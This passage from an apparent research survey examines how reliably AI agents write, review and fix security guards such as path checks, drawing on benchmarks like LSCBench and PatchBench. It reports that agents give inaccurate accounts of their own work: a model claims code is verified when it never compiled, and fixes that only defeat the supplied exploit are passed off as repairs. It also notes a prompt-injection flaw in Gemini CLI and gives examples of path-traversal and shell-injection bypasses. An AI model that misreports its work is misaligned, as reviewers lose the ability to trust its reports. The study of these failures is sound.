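Reviewers' odds of catching a flaw were also 4.55 times as high when the author had labelled the change as a bug fix, perhaps because reviewers read such changes more carefully. This should help them catch flawed fixes to guards, although many of the failed fixes in the previous section came from projects that review their changes.

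These results raise doubts about how well people can review code from AI agents, which can produce large changes quickly. Kwon argues that a team with time to study 200 new lines a day can't give 2,000 lines the same attention. The studies of human reviewers don't test this, because the changes in Braz and colleagues' experiments had at most 160 lines, and Paul and colleagues' records end in March 2019, before AI agents were writing code for such projects.

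### AI reviewers on permission code

A project that receives more code than people can read may use a language model to review it. Kwon tested whether detailed instructions help a model find problems in agent software, using the five files mentioned earlier. Three of them deal with permissions: OpenCode's AI-written table, the part of Hermes that handles approval of dangerous commands, and a module from the agent Goose that uses a language model to identify which tools only read data. The other two are a set of instructions for Hermes and code from OpenHuman that scores how fresh an agent's memories are.

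Before any AI reviewed the files, a quality-assurance engineer read them and noted eight problems, which served as the answer key. Few of these have much to do with security. Three concern the layout and completeness of the instructions, and another is code with too many nested conditions. The one most relevant to a guard is an error handler in Hermes that turns every failure into a refusal, so a crash looks the same as a refused command to the rest of the program. This error is on the safe side, because the command doesn't run.

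Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed each file under two sets of instructions. One was a protocol that had it check design, security, interfaces and maintainability in turn, then challenge its own findings. The other was a short request to find all design and security defects.

The protocol seemed to help at first. The model found two of the eight problems with it and none without it. But the reviews with the protocol came first in the same session, so they could have influenced the later ones, and the person grading the results knew which were which. Kwon repeated the test three times in separate sessions, using a grading model from another company that wasn't told which instructions each review had followed. Across the three runs, the reviewing model found 6 of a possible 24 problems with the protocol and 5 without it.

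Kwon then registered a plan for a larger test before running it. The test added eight files with publicly disclosed security flaws, which brought the total to 16 known problems, and seven files whose flaws developers had already fixed. Claude Haiku 5.5 and the larger Claude Opus 5.5 each used both sets of instructions, for 184 reviews in all. The table gives the effect on the share of problems found, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

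| Comparison | Full matches only | Partial matches included |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol instead of one sentence | −6.3 (−15.6 to +2.1) | −7.3 (−14.6 to −1.0) |
| Larger model instead of smaller | +16.7 (+7.3 to +26.0) | +5.2 (−2.1 to +13.5) |

The protocol didn't help, and may have done some harm. It was about 54 kilobytes long, so the problem could have been its length rather than its structure. Another 184 reviews with older models also showed no benefit. Kwon's official verdict was "cannot decide", because the plan had no rule for a protocol that did worse than a single sentence.

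Braz and colleagues found a similar pattern in human reviewers, who did much better when asked to look for security flaws, but adding a checklist didn't help further. For AI reviewers, the choice of model seems to matter more than the length of the instructions, so newer models may do better than these.

The larger test is little help in estimating how many flaws in guards an AI reviewer would find, because Kwon reports the differences between conditions rather than the detection rates themselves. Every review missed the same three of the 16 problems, and a fourth was found under only one of the four combinations of model and instructions.

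The best evidence on false alarms comes from the first run. Kwon combined the findings from both kinds of review, removed the labels and had models from three companies check them against the code. Claude judged 8 of about 75 findings factually wrong, Gemini 7 of 69, and GPT-5.5 14 of 69. The false-alarm rate was therefore roughly 10% to 20%, depending on the grader.

The reviews also overstated how serious the problems were. They put seven findings in the most serious class, and none of the three graders kept any there, although the graders used a stricter definition. In one of these findings, the AI reviewer reported as a serious flaw that Goose is left with an empty list of read-only tools when it can't read the language model's answer. This failure is safe, because an empty list means that no tool gets automatic approval.

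False findings can mislead human reviewers too. A human checker at first accepted one review's claim that other parts of OpenCode could modify its permission table. The checker withdrew the finding only after looking at the source code, where the table is private to its own file.

Kwon argues that a model reviewing its own code is likely to repeat the reasoning error that caused the flaw, so the choice of AI reviewer may also matter for this reason.

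### Searching an agent's code for known patterns

Static analysis tools automatically check source code for known kinds of flaws without running the program. Kwon ran one, Semgrep, on the four files that contain code, and it reported nothing. Another, Ruff, flagged the error handler in Hermes for catching every kind of error, but could not determine why that matters there.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, studying OpenClaw, an agent that works on the user's own computer and can use its shell, files, browser and messaging apps. They recovered usable vulnerable code for 446 of the 602 security advisories that OpenClaw's developers published between 31 January and 15 May 2026.

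Many of the flaws are in guards or close to them. Authorization bypasses account for 77 advisories, path traversals like Ana's for 31, and incomplete denylists for 16.

Zhang and colleagues used the 229 advisories published before April to write new rules for Semgrep and for CodeQL, an analysis tool from GitHub that can search for relationships between parts of a program. They tested the rules on the 217 later advisories, which they had not looked at while writing the rules.

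| Tool | Detected with standard rules | Detected with the new rules added |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 47 of 217 (21.7%) | 145 of 217 (66.8%) |
| CodeQL | 30 of 217 (13.8%) | 163 of 217 (75.1%) |

The standard rules mostly describe mistakes in ordinary web applications. Of the 15 flaws in the full collection that involved following symbolic links, Semgrep detected none with the standard rules and 13 with the new rules.

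These detection rates are based on a lenient standard. A tool scored a success if it flagged anything in a file that the fix later changed, even a harmless line unrelated to the flaw. A rule that flags a lot of code can therefore score well by chance.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the tools on all of OpenClaw's code as of June 2026. With the new rules, Semgrep produced 3,473 warnings and CodeQL 3,756. One reviewer examined 25 from each tool and judged three of each 25 (12%) to be correct. A correct warning meant only that the code matched the pattern, not that an attacker could exploit it.

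All the correct warnings came from narrow rules. One flags path checks that test only the start of a path, which is the mistake in Ana's `text_check`. The broadest rules, such as one that flags any path built from outside input without a nearby check, produced no correct warnings in the sample. They often misclassified a variable because of its name or missed a check in another function.

### Noticing code that isn't there

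Ana's incomplete fix is hard to catch because the flaw is in code that the developers didn't touch. The reviewer would see a diff like this:

```diff
 def read_file(path):
-    if not text_check(path):
+    if not resolved_check(path):
         raise PermissionError(path)
     return open(path).read()
```

Every line of the change is an improvement. The reviewer can find the flaw only by remembering that the harness has another file tool and reading that tool's code.

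None of the experiments on people included an unguarded second tool in another file. The closest case is the missing check in the vacation code, which 79% of reviewers overlooked in the first review even though the relevant lines were in front of them. An unguarded tool is probably harder to notice when it is in another file.

Reviewers can notice missing code when they have learned to expect it. In Paul and colleagues' records, they caught 71 omissions in which code failed to release a resource, and missed only 4. Programmers learn early that a program must later release whatever it reserves, and the two steps are often close together. A rule that all file tools must share the same check is specific to one harness, so a reviewer may never have learned it.

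Static analysis has the same strength and limitation. Many of Zhang and colleagues' rules look for functions that contain a risky operation but no suitable check. CodeQL detected none of 18 advisories about missing authorization with its standard rules, and 15 with their rules added. A similar rule for Ana's harness could require every function that opens a file to call `resolved_check`, and it would flag `write_file`.

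Such a rule can miss a faulty check if it defines a check too loosely. One of the published CodeQL rules looks for paths built from outside input, and treats a function as safe if it calls `startsWith` anywhere. If Ana's harness were written in JavaScript and made its original comparison inside the same function, the rule would not flag it, even though paths containing `..` would still get past the guard.

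Incomplete denylists are even harder to detect. Even with the new rules, Semgrep detected only 6 of the 16 and CodeQL 8. Zhang and colleagues explain that a list with a missing entry looks just like a complete one, so the tool would need separate information about what the list should contain.

A language model may know which tools a permission list leaves out. When an AI reviewer examined OpenCode's permission table for Kwon, it pointed out that five common command-line AI tools were missing. An AI reviewer could also help check a denylist, where a missing entry may let a dangerous command through.

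Models also overlook omissions. Kwon gave two Claude models a task with a secondary obligation, based on a real incident. The models missed the obligation in all six runs, even when told to verify their own work. In the original incident, inspecting the repository itself revealed the omission.

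## How often AI-written code is insecure in controlled tests

A language model that overlooks a missing check when reviewing a guard may also leave the check out when writing one. In the studies in this section, researchers gave models ordinary programming tasks that have both a safe and an unsafe solution, and counted how often the models wrote the unsafe one. None of the tasks involved writing a guard.

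### Early studies of Copilot and ChatGPT

Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran the best-known early test, using GitHub Copilot, which completes code as a programmer types. They built 89 scenarios around the weaknesses that MITRE, a US research organization, ranks as the most dangerous. Copilot wrote 1,689 programs for these scenarios, and about 40% were vulnerable. Two years later, Khoury and colleagues asked ChatGPT for 21 small programs, and only five were secure at the first attempt.

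Researchers measured these rates in situations they chose for being risky, so the rates don't show what share of all AI-written code is vulnerable. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?*, which summarizes both studies, adds that the prompts often contained partly vulnerable code, which probably inflated the results.

Perry and colleagues (2023) gave 47 participants five short security-related tasks and let some of them use an AI assistant. Those with the assistant often wrote less secure code, and according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), they were more likely to believe their code was secure. This is a particular problem for guards, because a developer who feels sure of a guard has less reason to test it with attacks before relying on it. The effect on the code itself may be small. *Décalage* (Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 58 students writing C in which an assistant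 raised the rate of critical bugs by no more than 10%.

### Two ways to score a program

Researchers can check AI-written code with static analysis, which is easy to run and works on a single function but can miss most of the flaws. In one early benchmark's test of Copilot, CodeQL found the targeted flaw in 18% of the samples, while manual review found it in 74%. Static analysis also doesn't check whether the code does its job, so a function that does nothing gets a perfect security score.

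The alternative is to run the program, first with ordinary input to see whether it works and then with an attack. This method tends to undercount flaws, because a program that withstands one attack may fail another. It also needs a task with a known attack, so most researchers start from software that has already had a vulnerability. The resulting rates therefore apply to tasks where a mistake is easy to make.

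A badly written security test can pass vulnerable code. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, planned to reuse a collection of existing tests, but found that many of them searched the source code for certain words, so a program could pass by including the right comment. They also describe a test from another benchmark that is meant to show that a program refuses to delete a protected file. It checks for the expected error message but not whether the file is still there.

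Tests for a guard can have the same fault:

```python
def test_refuses_delete():
    reply = agent_delete("/home/ana/notes.txt")
    assert "refused" in reply
```

A guard that deletes the file and then replies "refused" would pass. The test needs a second assertion, `assert os.path.exists("/home/ana/notes.txt")`.

### Veracode's 56% and what it covers

Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) covers the latest round of a test the company has run on more than 100 models. Each of the 80 tasks is one function with part of its code replaced by a comment describing what the missing part should do. There are five tasks for each combination of four programming languages and four kinds of flaw. Veracode checks the completed functions with its own static analysis product.

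The eleven models in the summer 2026 round wrote secure code in 56% of tasks on average, compared with 55% in the first report. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best at 68%, and six of the eleven scored between 50% and 53%. The previous year's best model, GPT-5 Mini, had scored 72%.

As The Next Web (2026) points out, Veracode sells tools that find and fix these flaws, so it benefits from an alarming result. But the choice of flaws probably matters more than the company's interests. The averages for all the models it has tested differ enormously by flaw:

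| Flaw | Secure solutions |
|---|---|
| Weak encryption algorithm | 87% |
| SQL injection | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% |
| Log injection (forged entries in a log) | 12% |

A test with only the first two flaws would have averaged about 85%, and one with only the last two about 14%. The 56% therefore depends largely on the mix of flaws tested, and it can't be used as a general failure rate for AI-written code.

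Veracode says the difference arises because the safe way to write a database query is the same in every program, so a model can learn it as a pattern. Preventing the other two flaws requires knowing which data came from an outsider, which a single function may not show.

Veracode left out path-handling flaws because a model can't know which paths an application should allow. A path guard enforces that kind of rule, so the 56% figure is very weak evidence about guards.

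### Newer models have improved, unevenly

Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) found in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* that models have steadily improved at security, despite the flat average. They had 32 models from seven families attempt each of the 119 single-function tasks in CWEval 100 times, then ran all 380,800 programs against an attack.

In every family, the newest generation wrote more working, secure code than the first. In the newest generation, the share of programs that worked but failed the attack still ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rate of log injection flaws stayed close to the maximum in every family, which agrees with Veracode's result. Progress seems to have stalled on certain flaws rather than on security as a whole.

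The leading OpenAI and DeepSeek models got much better at avoiding path traversal, the flaw in Ana's `text_check`, but every other model in the newest generation left the flaw in at least half of its working solutions.

A newer model can also write less secure code than the one it replaces. GPT-5.6 Luna did worse than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weaknesses that Santos de Moura and colleagues examined closely. In one task, the program had to search a text for whatever the user typed. Earlier models from three companies wrote code that searched for those exact characters, but their successors wrote code that treated the input as a regular expression, which describes a pattern to match. An attacker can enter a pattern that takes the program a very long time to process. A guard that accepts patterns from outside could hang in the same way. Developers who have a newer model rewrite a guard would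 therefore need to repeat the security tests.

### Attacks on code in whole projects

Agents usually work on a whole project, which gives them more information than a single function would, but also more to get wrong. BaxBench, an early test on this scale, has 392 tasks that involve building the server side of a web application. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports that attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs.

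*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SusVibes, a set of 186 feature requests from 100 Python projects. A human developer had introduced a vulnerability when carrying out each request. An agent using Claude 4 Sonnet received the same requests, with no security guidance, and produced code that was both working and secure for 11.8% of them. Of its working solutions, 79.3% were insecure. Other researchers have built similar tests for C and C++, including SecRepoBench, with 318 tasks, and SecureVibeBench, with 105.

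The security company Endor Labs maintains a ranking of agents based on SusVibes. In June, Compagna (2026) reported a middling result for Claude Fable 5. In September, *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5's successor, Claude Fable 5.1, had taken first place, with GPT-6 Astra just behind.

Wu and colleagues built a benchmark, LSCBench, from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages. They turned each one into three tasks: filling in the affected functions, rewriting the affected files, and rebuilding a larger part of the project. The instructions described what the code should do but never mentioned security. Of the six agents tested, Claude Fable 5 did best.

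| Test and model | Working | Working and secure | Share of working solutions with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes, Claude 4 Sonnet | 57% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Endor Labs, Claude Fable 5 | 59.8% | 19.0% | 68% |
| Endor Labs, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |
| LSCBench, Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 72% |

The last column matters most to a developer who accepts code once it works. Even with the best result, more than half of the solutions they accepted would contain the flaw.

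The rows aren't strictly comparable. Wu and colleagues favoured vulnerabilities with large fixes in large projects, which should make their tasks harder. Results also depend on the harness. In the Endor Labs test, Claude Fable 5's secure share was 19% with Claude Code and 29% with the code editor Cursor.

Models may also have seen the answers during training, because the original vulnerabilities and their fixes are public. Endor Labs found solutions that reproduced long comments from the real fix, or a CVE number that wasn't in the task. It now excludes such cases from its scores. Memorization can also lower scores. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced a project's original code, including the vulnerability.

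Members of Alibaba's Qwen team helped create LSCBench, which tested six models, including one from Alibaba. That model came third, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

The agents were also inconsistent. Claude Fable 5 avoided the flaw in at least one of the three versions for 57 of the 150 vulnerabilities, but in all three versions for only 18. A correct path check for one file tool is therefore weak evidence that the same agent will write a correct one for the next.

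### Mistakes that depend on an unstated rule

The six agents' results on LSCBench varied greatly with the type of flaw. These are the ones most relevant to guards, with memory errors for comparison:

| Flaw | Vulnerabilities in the test | Share of working solutions without the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | 24 | 44% |
| Operating system command injection | 12 | 38% |
| Path traversal | 18 | 26% |
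| Incorrect authorization | 9 | 21% |
| Faulty input validation | 15 | 18% |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | 3% |

The last of these lets an outsider make a server fetch something it shouldn't, such as a private page or a file on its own disk.

Command injection has a remedy that needs no knowledge of the rest of the program. In one task, the agents had to write code that attaches a disk using paths supplied by a user. In simplified form, they chose between these two lines:

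```python
subprocess.run("mount " + source + " " + target, shell=True)
subprocess.run(["mount", source, target])
```

The unsafe form passes a line of text to the shell, so a user who enters `/data; rm notes.txt` as the source can run a second command. The safe form passes each path as a separate argument and never starts a shell. Four of the six agents used the safe form.

Request forgery usually requires a rule about what the server may fetch, and the instructions in LSCBench never stated one. One task came from LocalAI, a program that runs AI models on the user's own computer. The agents had to write a function that fetches the content at an address, including addresses that begin with `file://` and refer to a file on the server. All six wrote something like this:

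```python
def fetch(url):
    path = url.removeprefix("file://")
    real = os.path.realpath(path)
    return open(real).read()
```

The function works, but it will also read the server's list of user accounts. The real developers fixed the flaw by checking, after the `realpath` line, that the file is still inside the folder for models. Ana's `resolved_check` makes the same check, but none of the six agents included this check.

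GPT-5.6 Sol tested its version of this function before submitting it, but all the test files were in the permitted folder, so the tests couldn't have detected that the check was missing.

### Does it help to ask for secure code?

Ilya Kabanov, the founder of the research lab TheWeatherReport.ai, tested several ways developers can mention security when they ask a model for code. He gave four models 200 tasks from SusVibes and from CyberSecEval, an older benchmark of short code samples. The security company Checkmarx paid for the study, but Checkmarx's *Capability Without Security* says that Kabanov's lab kept full control of the design and conclusions.

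Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports the results. The models' code worked in 83% to 95% of tasks, up from 44% to 61% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The share that was also secure was much lower, and depended on the method:

| Method | Working and secure |
|---|---|
| No security instruction | 24% to 36% |
| Instruction to follow security best practice | 1 to 8 points higher on SusVibes |
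| Threat model before writing the code | 43% to 49% |
| Threat model, then a security review | 47% to 56% |

Each range covers the four models. A threat model is a list of what an attacker might try and how the program should prevent it. Adding the threat model and the review made the work four to five times as expensive. Telling the models to reason harder didn't improve security, and it halved the number of working solutions.

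Wu and colleagues got a much larger effect from a single sentence, which asked for code that was secure and "free of any plausible vulnerabilities". They added it to all 450 tasks for four of their six models:

| Model | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

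The studies used different models, tasks and wording, so it isn't clear why their results differ so much. One possible reason is that Wu and colleagues' sentence sets a goal for the finished code, whereas "follow best practice" is vague. DeepSeek-V4-Pro didn't improve, which shows that the choice of model matters too. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) cites evidence that such prompts change which flaws appear without reliably reducing the total.

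In Wu and colleagues' test, the sentence asking for security helped most with flaws that have a known remedy. With it, about half of the solutions to path-handling tasks from the three models that improved were both working and secure. Results on request forgery hardly improved. A general request for security doesn't specify which files or servers should be off limits.

### When the plan and the code disagree

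In several of the failures that Kabanov examined, the model's plan included the right defence, but the code left it out. For example, an agent could tell Ana it will add the better path check to every file tool, then add it only to `read_file`.

*Décalage* measured how often this happens in small models, which have far fewer parameters than those above and can run on a laptop. Mahmud and colleagues gave four of these models 166 passages from real software requirements, each once with a plain instruction and once with an instruction to write secure code. The models had to explain each function in a few steps and then write it in C++.

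The secure version raised the share of steps that discussed security from 7.1% to 18.1%, and the share of functions with a recognizable check rose from 23% to 39%. But at least half of the functions whose explanation mentioned a check didn't contain one.

That fraction may be too high, because the researchers' program recognized only certain ways of writing a check and would have missed one in a separate function. It could also be too low, because the program counted any check, even if it wasn't the one in the explanation. Large models probably do better, but Kabanov's examples show them making the same mistake.

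An agent's report on finished work can be wrong as well. In one LSCBench task, the agents had to write a service that imports settings from uploaded files. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reported that its file was complete and verified, but it had never managed to compile the code, which called a function that doesn't exist.

Kimi-K3's report on the same task was accurate but easy to misread. The agent wrote 33 checks of its own, and the code passed them all, but the checks used only harmless or damaged files, none designed as an attack. The hidden tests uploaded files containing instructions to create new files or contact another computer, and the server followed those instructions.

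Some of the agents' explanations of their code are correct. For the disk task, Claude Fable 5 volunteered that it passed the arguments as a list to prevent command injection, and the code did so. A reviewer can use such explanations to decide where to look, but still has to find each promised check in the code and test it with hostile input.

Reviewing AI-written code for security is expensive because you can't tell whether a solution is secure from the fact that it works. Haynes estimates that Claude Fable 5.1 produced secure solutions for about $10 each in the Endor Labs test, and that having people review all the solutions from the same run would cost roughly $7,800 in time.

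### Is human code any better?

The tests on whole projects can't show whether agents write more secure code than people do. Zhao et al. and Wu et al. chose tasks where the original code had a vulnerability, and people wrote most or all of that code. The original developers would therefore score 0%. An agent that scores 25% isn't necessarily better than those developers, who may have handled hundreds of similar tasks correctly.

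Asare and colleagues' study of Copilot has the same limitation. They recreated situations in which people had introduced vulnerabilities into C and C++ programs. Copilot repeated the mistake more often than it wrote the corrected version, but it didn't repeat it every time.

A fair comparison requires people and models to solve the same tasks, which should not be chosen because one side failed them. *The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) compared 8,918 C++ programs that people and three models had written for 851 programming-contest problems. In static analysis, the two groups appeared equally safe. When the researchers ran the programs with tools that detect memory errors and undefined operations, the AI-written ones were about twice as likely to have a confirmed violation. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for program length and the number of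 tests passed.

A third method gave the opposite result, flagging human-written code more often than AI-written code among the programs it could reach a verdict on. It uses mathematical reasoning to search for any input, up to a certain size, that would cause an error.

Chong and colleagues used static analysis to compare C code written by GPT-4o with C code written by people. According to Livshits, they found 11.2% more security issues in the model's solutions to short programming problems and 7.1% more in its versions of standard algorithms. The model often left out checks on the size of a number or a block of memory.

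All of these models are well behind the current ones, and contest programmers have little reason to defend against hostile input. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* found that code from developers' real conversations with ChatGPT was about as likely to be vulnerable as code that developers wrote themselves, although the tasks differed. The evidence ranges from no difference to about twice the risk for AI-written code. None of these studies compares a late-2026 model with professional developers on security-sensitive tasks, so there is little basis for assuming that a guard is safer or less safe because a person wrote it.

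### From web applications to guards

Several of the flaws in these tests also occur in guards. Authorization errors and path traversals were common in the OpenClaw advisories that Zhang and colleagues studied, and an agent's file tool could just as easily lack the check that was missing from LocalAI.

However, the benchmarks deliberately leave security out of the instructions, while a developer who asks for a guard is asking for security. The developer might write "refuse any path outside `/home/ana/site`", which states the rule that the agents in the LocalAI task had to work out for themselves. The tests with a security reminder are therefore closer to a request for a guard than those without one, and stating the rule in full might produce even better results.

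But even a clear request leaves gaps. Ana's doesn't mention symbolic links, folders whose names begin with the same letters, or the tool that edits notebooks. The model has to think of these itself, and this kind of reasoning failed most often in LSCBench. If nobody has tried to get past an AI-written path check, it is reasonable to assume a roughly 50% chance that it has a vulnerability. This estimate comes mainly from the results on path handling with a security reminder, and testing actual guards could easily change it.

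The command injection results probably make command denylists look more reliable than they are. A web application can avoid the flaw by not starting a shell, but an agent's shell tool has to start one, so its guard must determine what an arbitrary line of shell code would do. None of these benchmarks includes such a task.

The attacks in these benchmarks are also milder than those a guard may face. Each benchmark runs a fixed set of attacks, usually based on one known vulnerability, and some solutions that withstand them would probably fail against a persistent agent or attacker.

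The design of the surrounding code may matter as much as the choice of model. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested whether programs properly check the signature on a login token. Among working solutions, 73% of those in Go were insecure, compared with 4% of those in Python. The same models wrote both, but the Python library won't read a token unless the programmer specifies which signature method to accept. Ana's developers could similarly give all their tools a single function for opening files, with the path check built in. Any new tool a model adds would then get the check automatically, provided the tool can't open files in any other way.

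## How often AI-written security fixes hold up in controlled tests

When someone reports a flaw in a guard, its developers may ask an agent to fix it. The agent usually gets the code, a description of the flaw and a proof of concept, and works until the proof of concept fails. Suppose Ana's developers do this with the original `text_check` and the PoC that reads `/home/ana/site/../notes.txt`. An agent might add one condition:

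```python
def text_check(path):
    return path.startswith(ROOT) and ".." not in path
```

The PoC no longer works, but the check still accepts a path into `site-old` and a link that leads out of the folder. It also refuses `/home/ana/site/draft..html`, a harmless file with two dots in its name. Replaying the PoC would reveal none of these problems, so the developers would have to try other attacks to find the remaining holes and open ordinary files to find what the fix broke.

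### Why stopping the PoC is a poor test

Many tests of AI-written fixes have only replayed the proof-of-concept exploit (PoC). *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this inflates the results. It started with SEC-bench, an existing set of 300 flaws in C and C++ programs. Fixes by OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the PoC for 97.3% of them.

One reason to doubt this score is that the real fixes are public, so a model may have memorized them. Across three agents, an average of 25% of the fixes closely matched the developers' own. The figure was 11% when the same models saw only the faulty code and couldn't explore the project. Some matches may be coincidence, since a simple flaw can have one obvious fix.

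The places that Codex edited were also suspicious. When a program crashes, the error report lists the functions that were running at the time, and Codex changed one of those functions in 81% of its fixes. In 92 of the 300 tasks, the developers had fixed the flaw outside the listed functions, yet 64% of Codex's fixes for these tasks changed a listed function and still stopped the proof-of-concept exploit.

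A flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language, shows how this can happen. mruby compiles a program, then runs the result on a virtual machine. The compiler passes up to 14 function arguments one by one, but it packs 15 or more into an array (a list), which the virtual machine is written to receive.

Some assignments add two extra arguments, so the compiler should start packing when there are 13 others. It set this limit correctly at first but later compared the count with 14 instead. With exactly 13 others, it left all 15 arguments unpacked. The virtual machine then treated an ordinary value as the address of an array and read the wrong part of memory.

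The developers corrected the comparison in the compiler. The agent instead added a check where the virtual machine had crashed, in the code that replaces part of a string, to confirm that the first argument is an array. This stopped the PoC but left the compiler's mistake in place, so a similar assignment to part of an array still caused the bad read. If the first argument to the string operation was a real array, the new check accepted it. The program then used that array's contents as the whole list of arguments and produced a wrong answer without crashing.

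### How PatchBench checks a fix

Shen and colleagues built a benchmark of 213 tasks from 32 projects. In every task, the real fix is outside the functions listed in the crash report, so an agent can't find the right place just by following the report.

To keep agents from reusing memorized fixes, the researchers moved each flaw into the newest version of the project that could still contain it. They then rewrote the surrounding code, for example by renaming variables and restructuring loops, so that the original fix no longer fit. Among the three agents they checked for memorization, the share of fixes that closely matched the original fell from between 22% and 28% to at most 1.4%. They also examined every original fix by hand and discarded tasks where the fix had missed the cause of the flaw.

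Each AI-written fix then went through three levels of checking:

1. The fixed program must survive the original PoC.
2. It must also survive related attacks. Fuzzers, which are programs that generate large numbers of inputs, searched for other ways to trigger the same flaw. The more productive of two methods found a median of 33 per flaw.
3. It must keep its intended behaviour. On harmless inputs, it has to give the same output as a correctly fixed version and cause no new memory errors. It also has to pass the project's own tests.

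Eleven agents attempted all the tasks, with no web access. The table gives five of them and the overall average.

| Agent and model | Stopped the PoC | Stopped related attacks too | Kept intended behaviour | Passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
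| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| Average of all eleven | 83.1% | 65.9% | 63.4% | 45.3% |

Checking only whether a fix stopped the proof-of-concept exploit gave an average success rate of 83.1%, which is 1.83 times the 45.3% rate of correct fixes. GPT-5 stopped far more of these exploits than Gemini 3.5 Flash but produced slightly fewer correct fixes, so this check also ranked the two models in the wrong order.

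Codex wrote 207 fixes that stopped the proof-of-concept exploit, and 126 of them passed every check. The other 81 (39%) were wrong, although a developer who only reran the exploit would have accepted them. A related attack still worked against 33 of the 81. The remaining 48 withstood every attack but changed what the program does.

About half of the 81 fixes relied on an overly narrow check near the crash. In RDKit, a chemistry library, Codex enlarged only the block of memory that had overflowed, but other inputs carried the same bad values to different blocks. Some agents went too far instead. One stopped an overflow in nDPI, a tool that identifies network traffic, by deleting all the code that extracted details of encrypted connections.

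The agents had instructions to fix the underlying cause, but the command they were given to check their work only replayed the proof-of-concept exploit. Increasing the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task raised Codex's success rate only from 59.2% to 61.5%, and 67 tasks were not solved by any of the eleven agents.

Shen and colleagues read the fixes that had passed the full set of checks and found that about 7% of those from Codex still left part of the cause in place. However, PatchBench's tasks are harder than average, because in all of them the developers' own fix was outside the code listed in the crash report. In SEC-bench, that was true of only 92 of 300 cases.

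The number of holes found also depends on how hard someone looks. *P2Patch* (2026) describes a system that keeps attacking a program after fixing it. In 41% of runs, it produced a fix that stopped the first exploit but not a later one for the same flaw. The most comparable figure for Codex in PatchBench is 16% (33 of 207). The two tests used different flaws and models, but attacks aimed at the fixed program will probably find more holes than inputs prepared in advance. Someone attacking a guard would also target its current version.

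### 1Password's test on six difficult flaws

PatchBench covers only flaws in C and C++ programs that a memory-checking tool can detect. Such tools don't detect a guard that wrongly allows a command. A test by the password-manager company 1Password, reported in *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), used more varied flaws, including one in an AI agent.

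The six flaws became public between late March and mid-May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. They were in the Linux kernel, the Chrome browser, the mail server Exim, the message broker ActiveMQ, the framework Spring AI and Google's coding agent Gemini CLI. For *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D.*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet chose only flaws whose real fix affected several files, functions or paths through the code.

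Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, worked under three sets of conditions: a single attempt, repeated attempts with a checking tool, and free exploration. Each flaw had nine prompts, some of which contained wrong information. With 20 attempts at each combination, this gave 540 fixes per flaw and model, or 6,480 in all. 1Password excluded 400 in which the model seemed to have looked for the real fix, leaving 6,080:

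| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

Most of the failed fixes left the flaw open without adding another. According to TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*, 49.3% of all fixes failed this way, 2.3% closed the flaw but added another, and 2.2% left the flaw open and added another.

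Some of the changes in behaviour would be serious in a guard, such as replacing an allowlist with a denylist or rejecting valid input along with malicious input.

More than a third of the fixes that closed the flaw were still fragile, because they blocked a route to the dangerous operation but left the operation in place. Spring AI, for example, passed users' text to a component that could run it as code. The correct fix was to replace this component with a restricted one, but both models often kept it and neutralized certain characters in the text instead. A command denylist has the same weakness, because it leaves the shell as powerful as before.

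Of the six flaws, the one in Gemini CLI most resembles a failed guardrail. It let planted instructions get past the agent's trust check and run code, and it had the highest possible severity score, 10.0. The average clean-fix rate of 26.0% is weak evidence of how often this flaw was fixed cleanly, because 1Password found that rates varied considerably among the six.

The accuracy of the guidance also mattered. The share of clean fixes rose to 31% when the prompt contained only correct information and fell to 15% when it gave the wrong cause or the wrong kind of fix. If Ana's developers told an agent that the problem was "paths containing `..`", they would be partly wrong, and the agent might well respond with the `".." not in path` condition.

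### The dispute over 1Password's figures

Critics objected that the test had held the models back. *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, Wheeler's guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, summarizes a review of the data by the security company Trail of Bits. Trail of Bits found that some prompts told the agents to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to run tests, and that the models used their default reasoning settings rather than the highest. It also found that 2,634 of 3,067 fixes (86%) stopped the supplied exploit, but accepted that this figure greatly overstates how many vulnerabilities were repaired.

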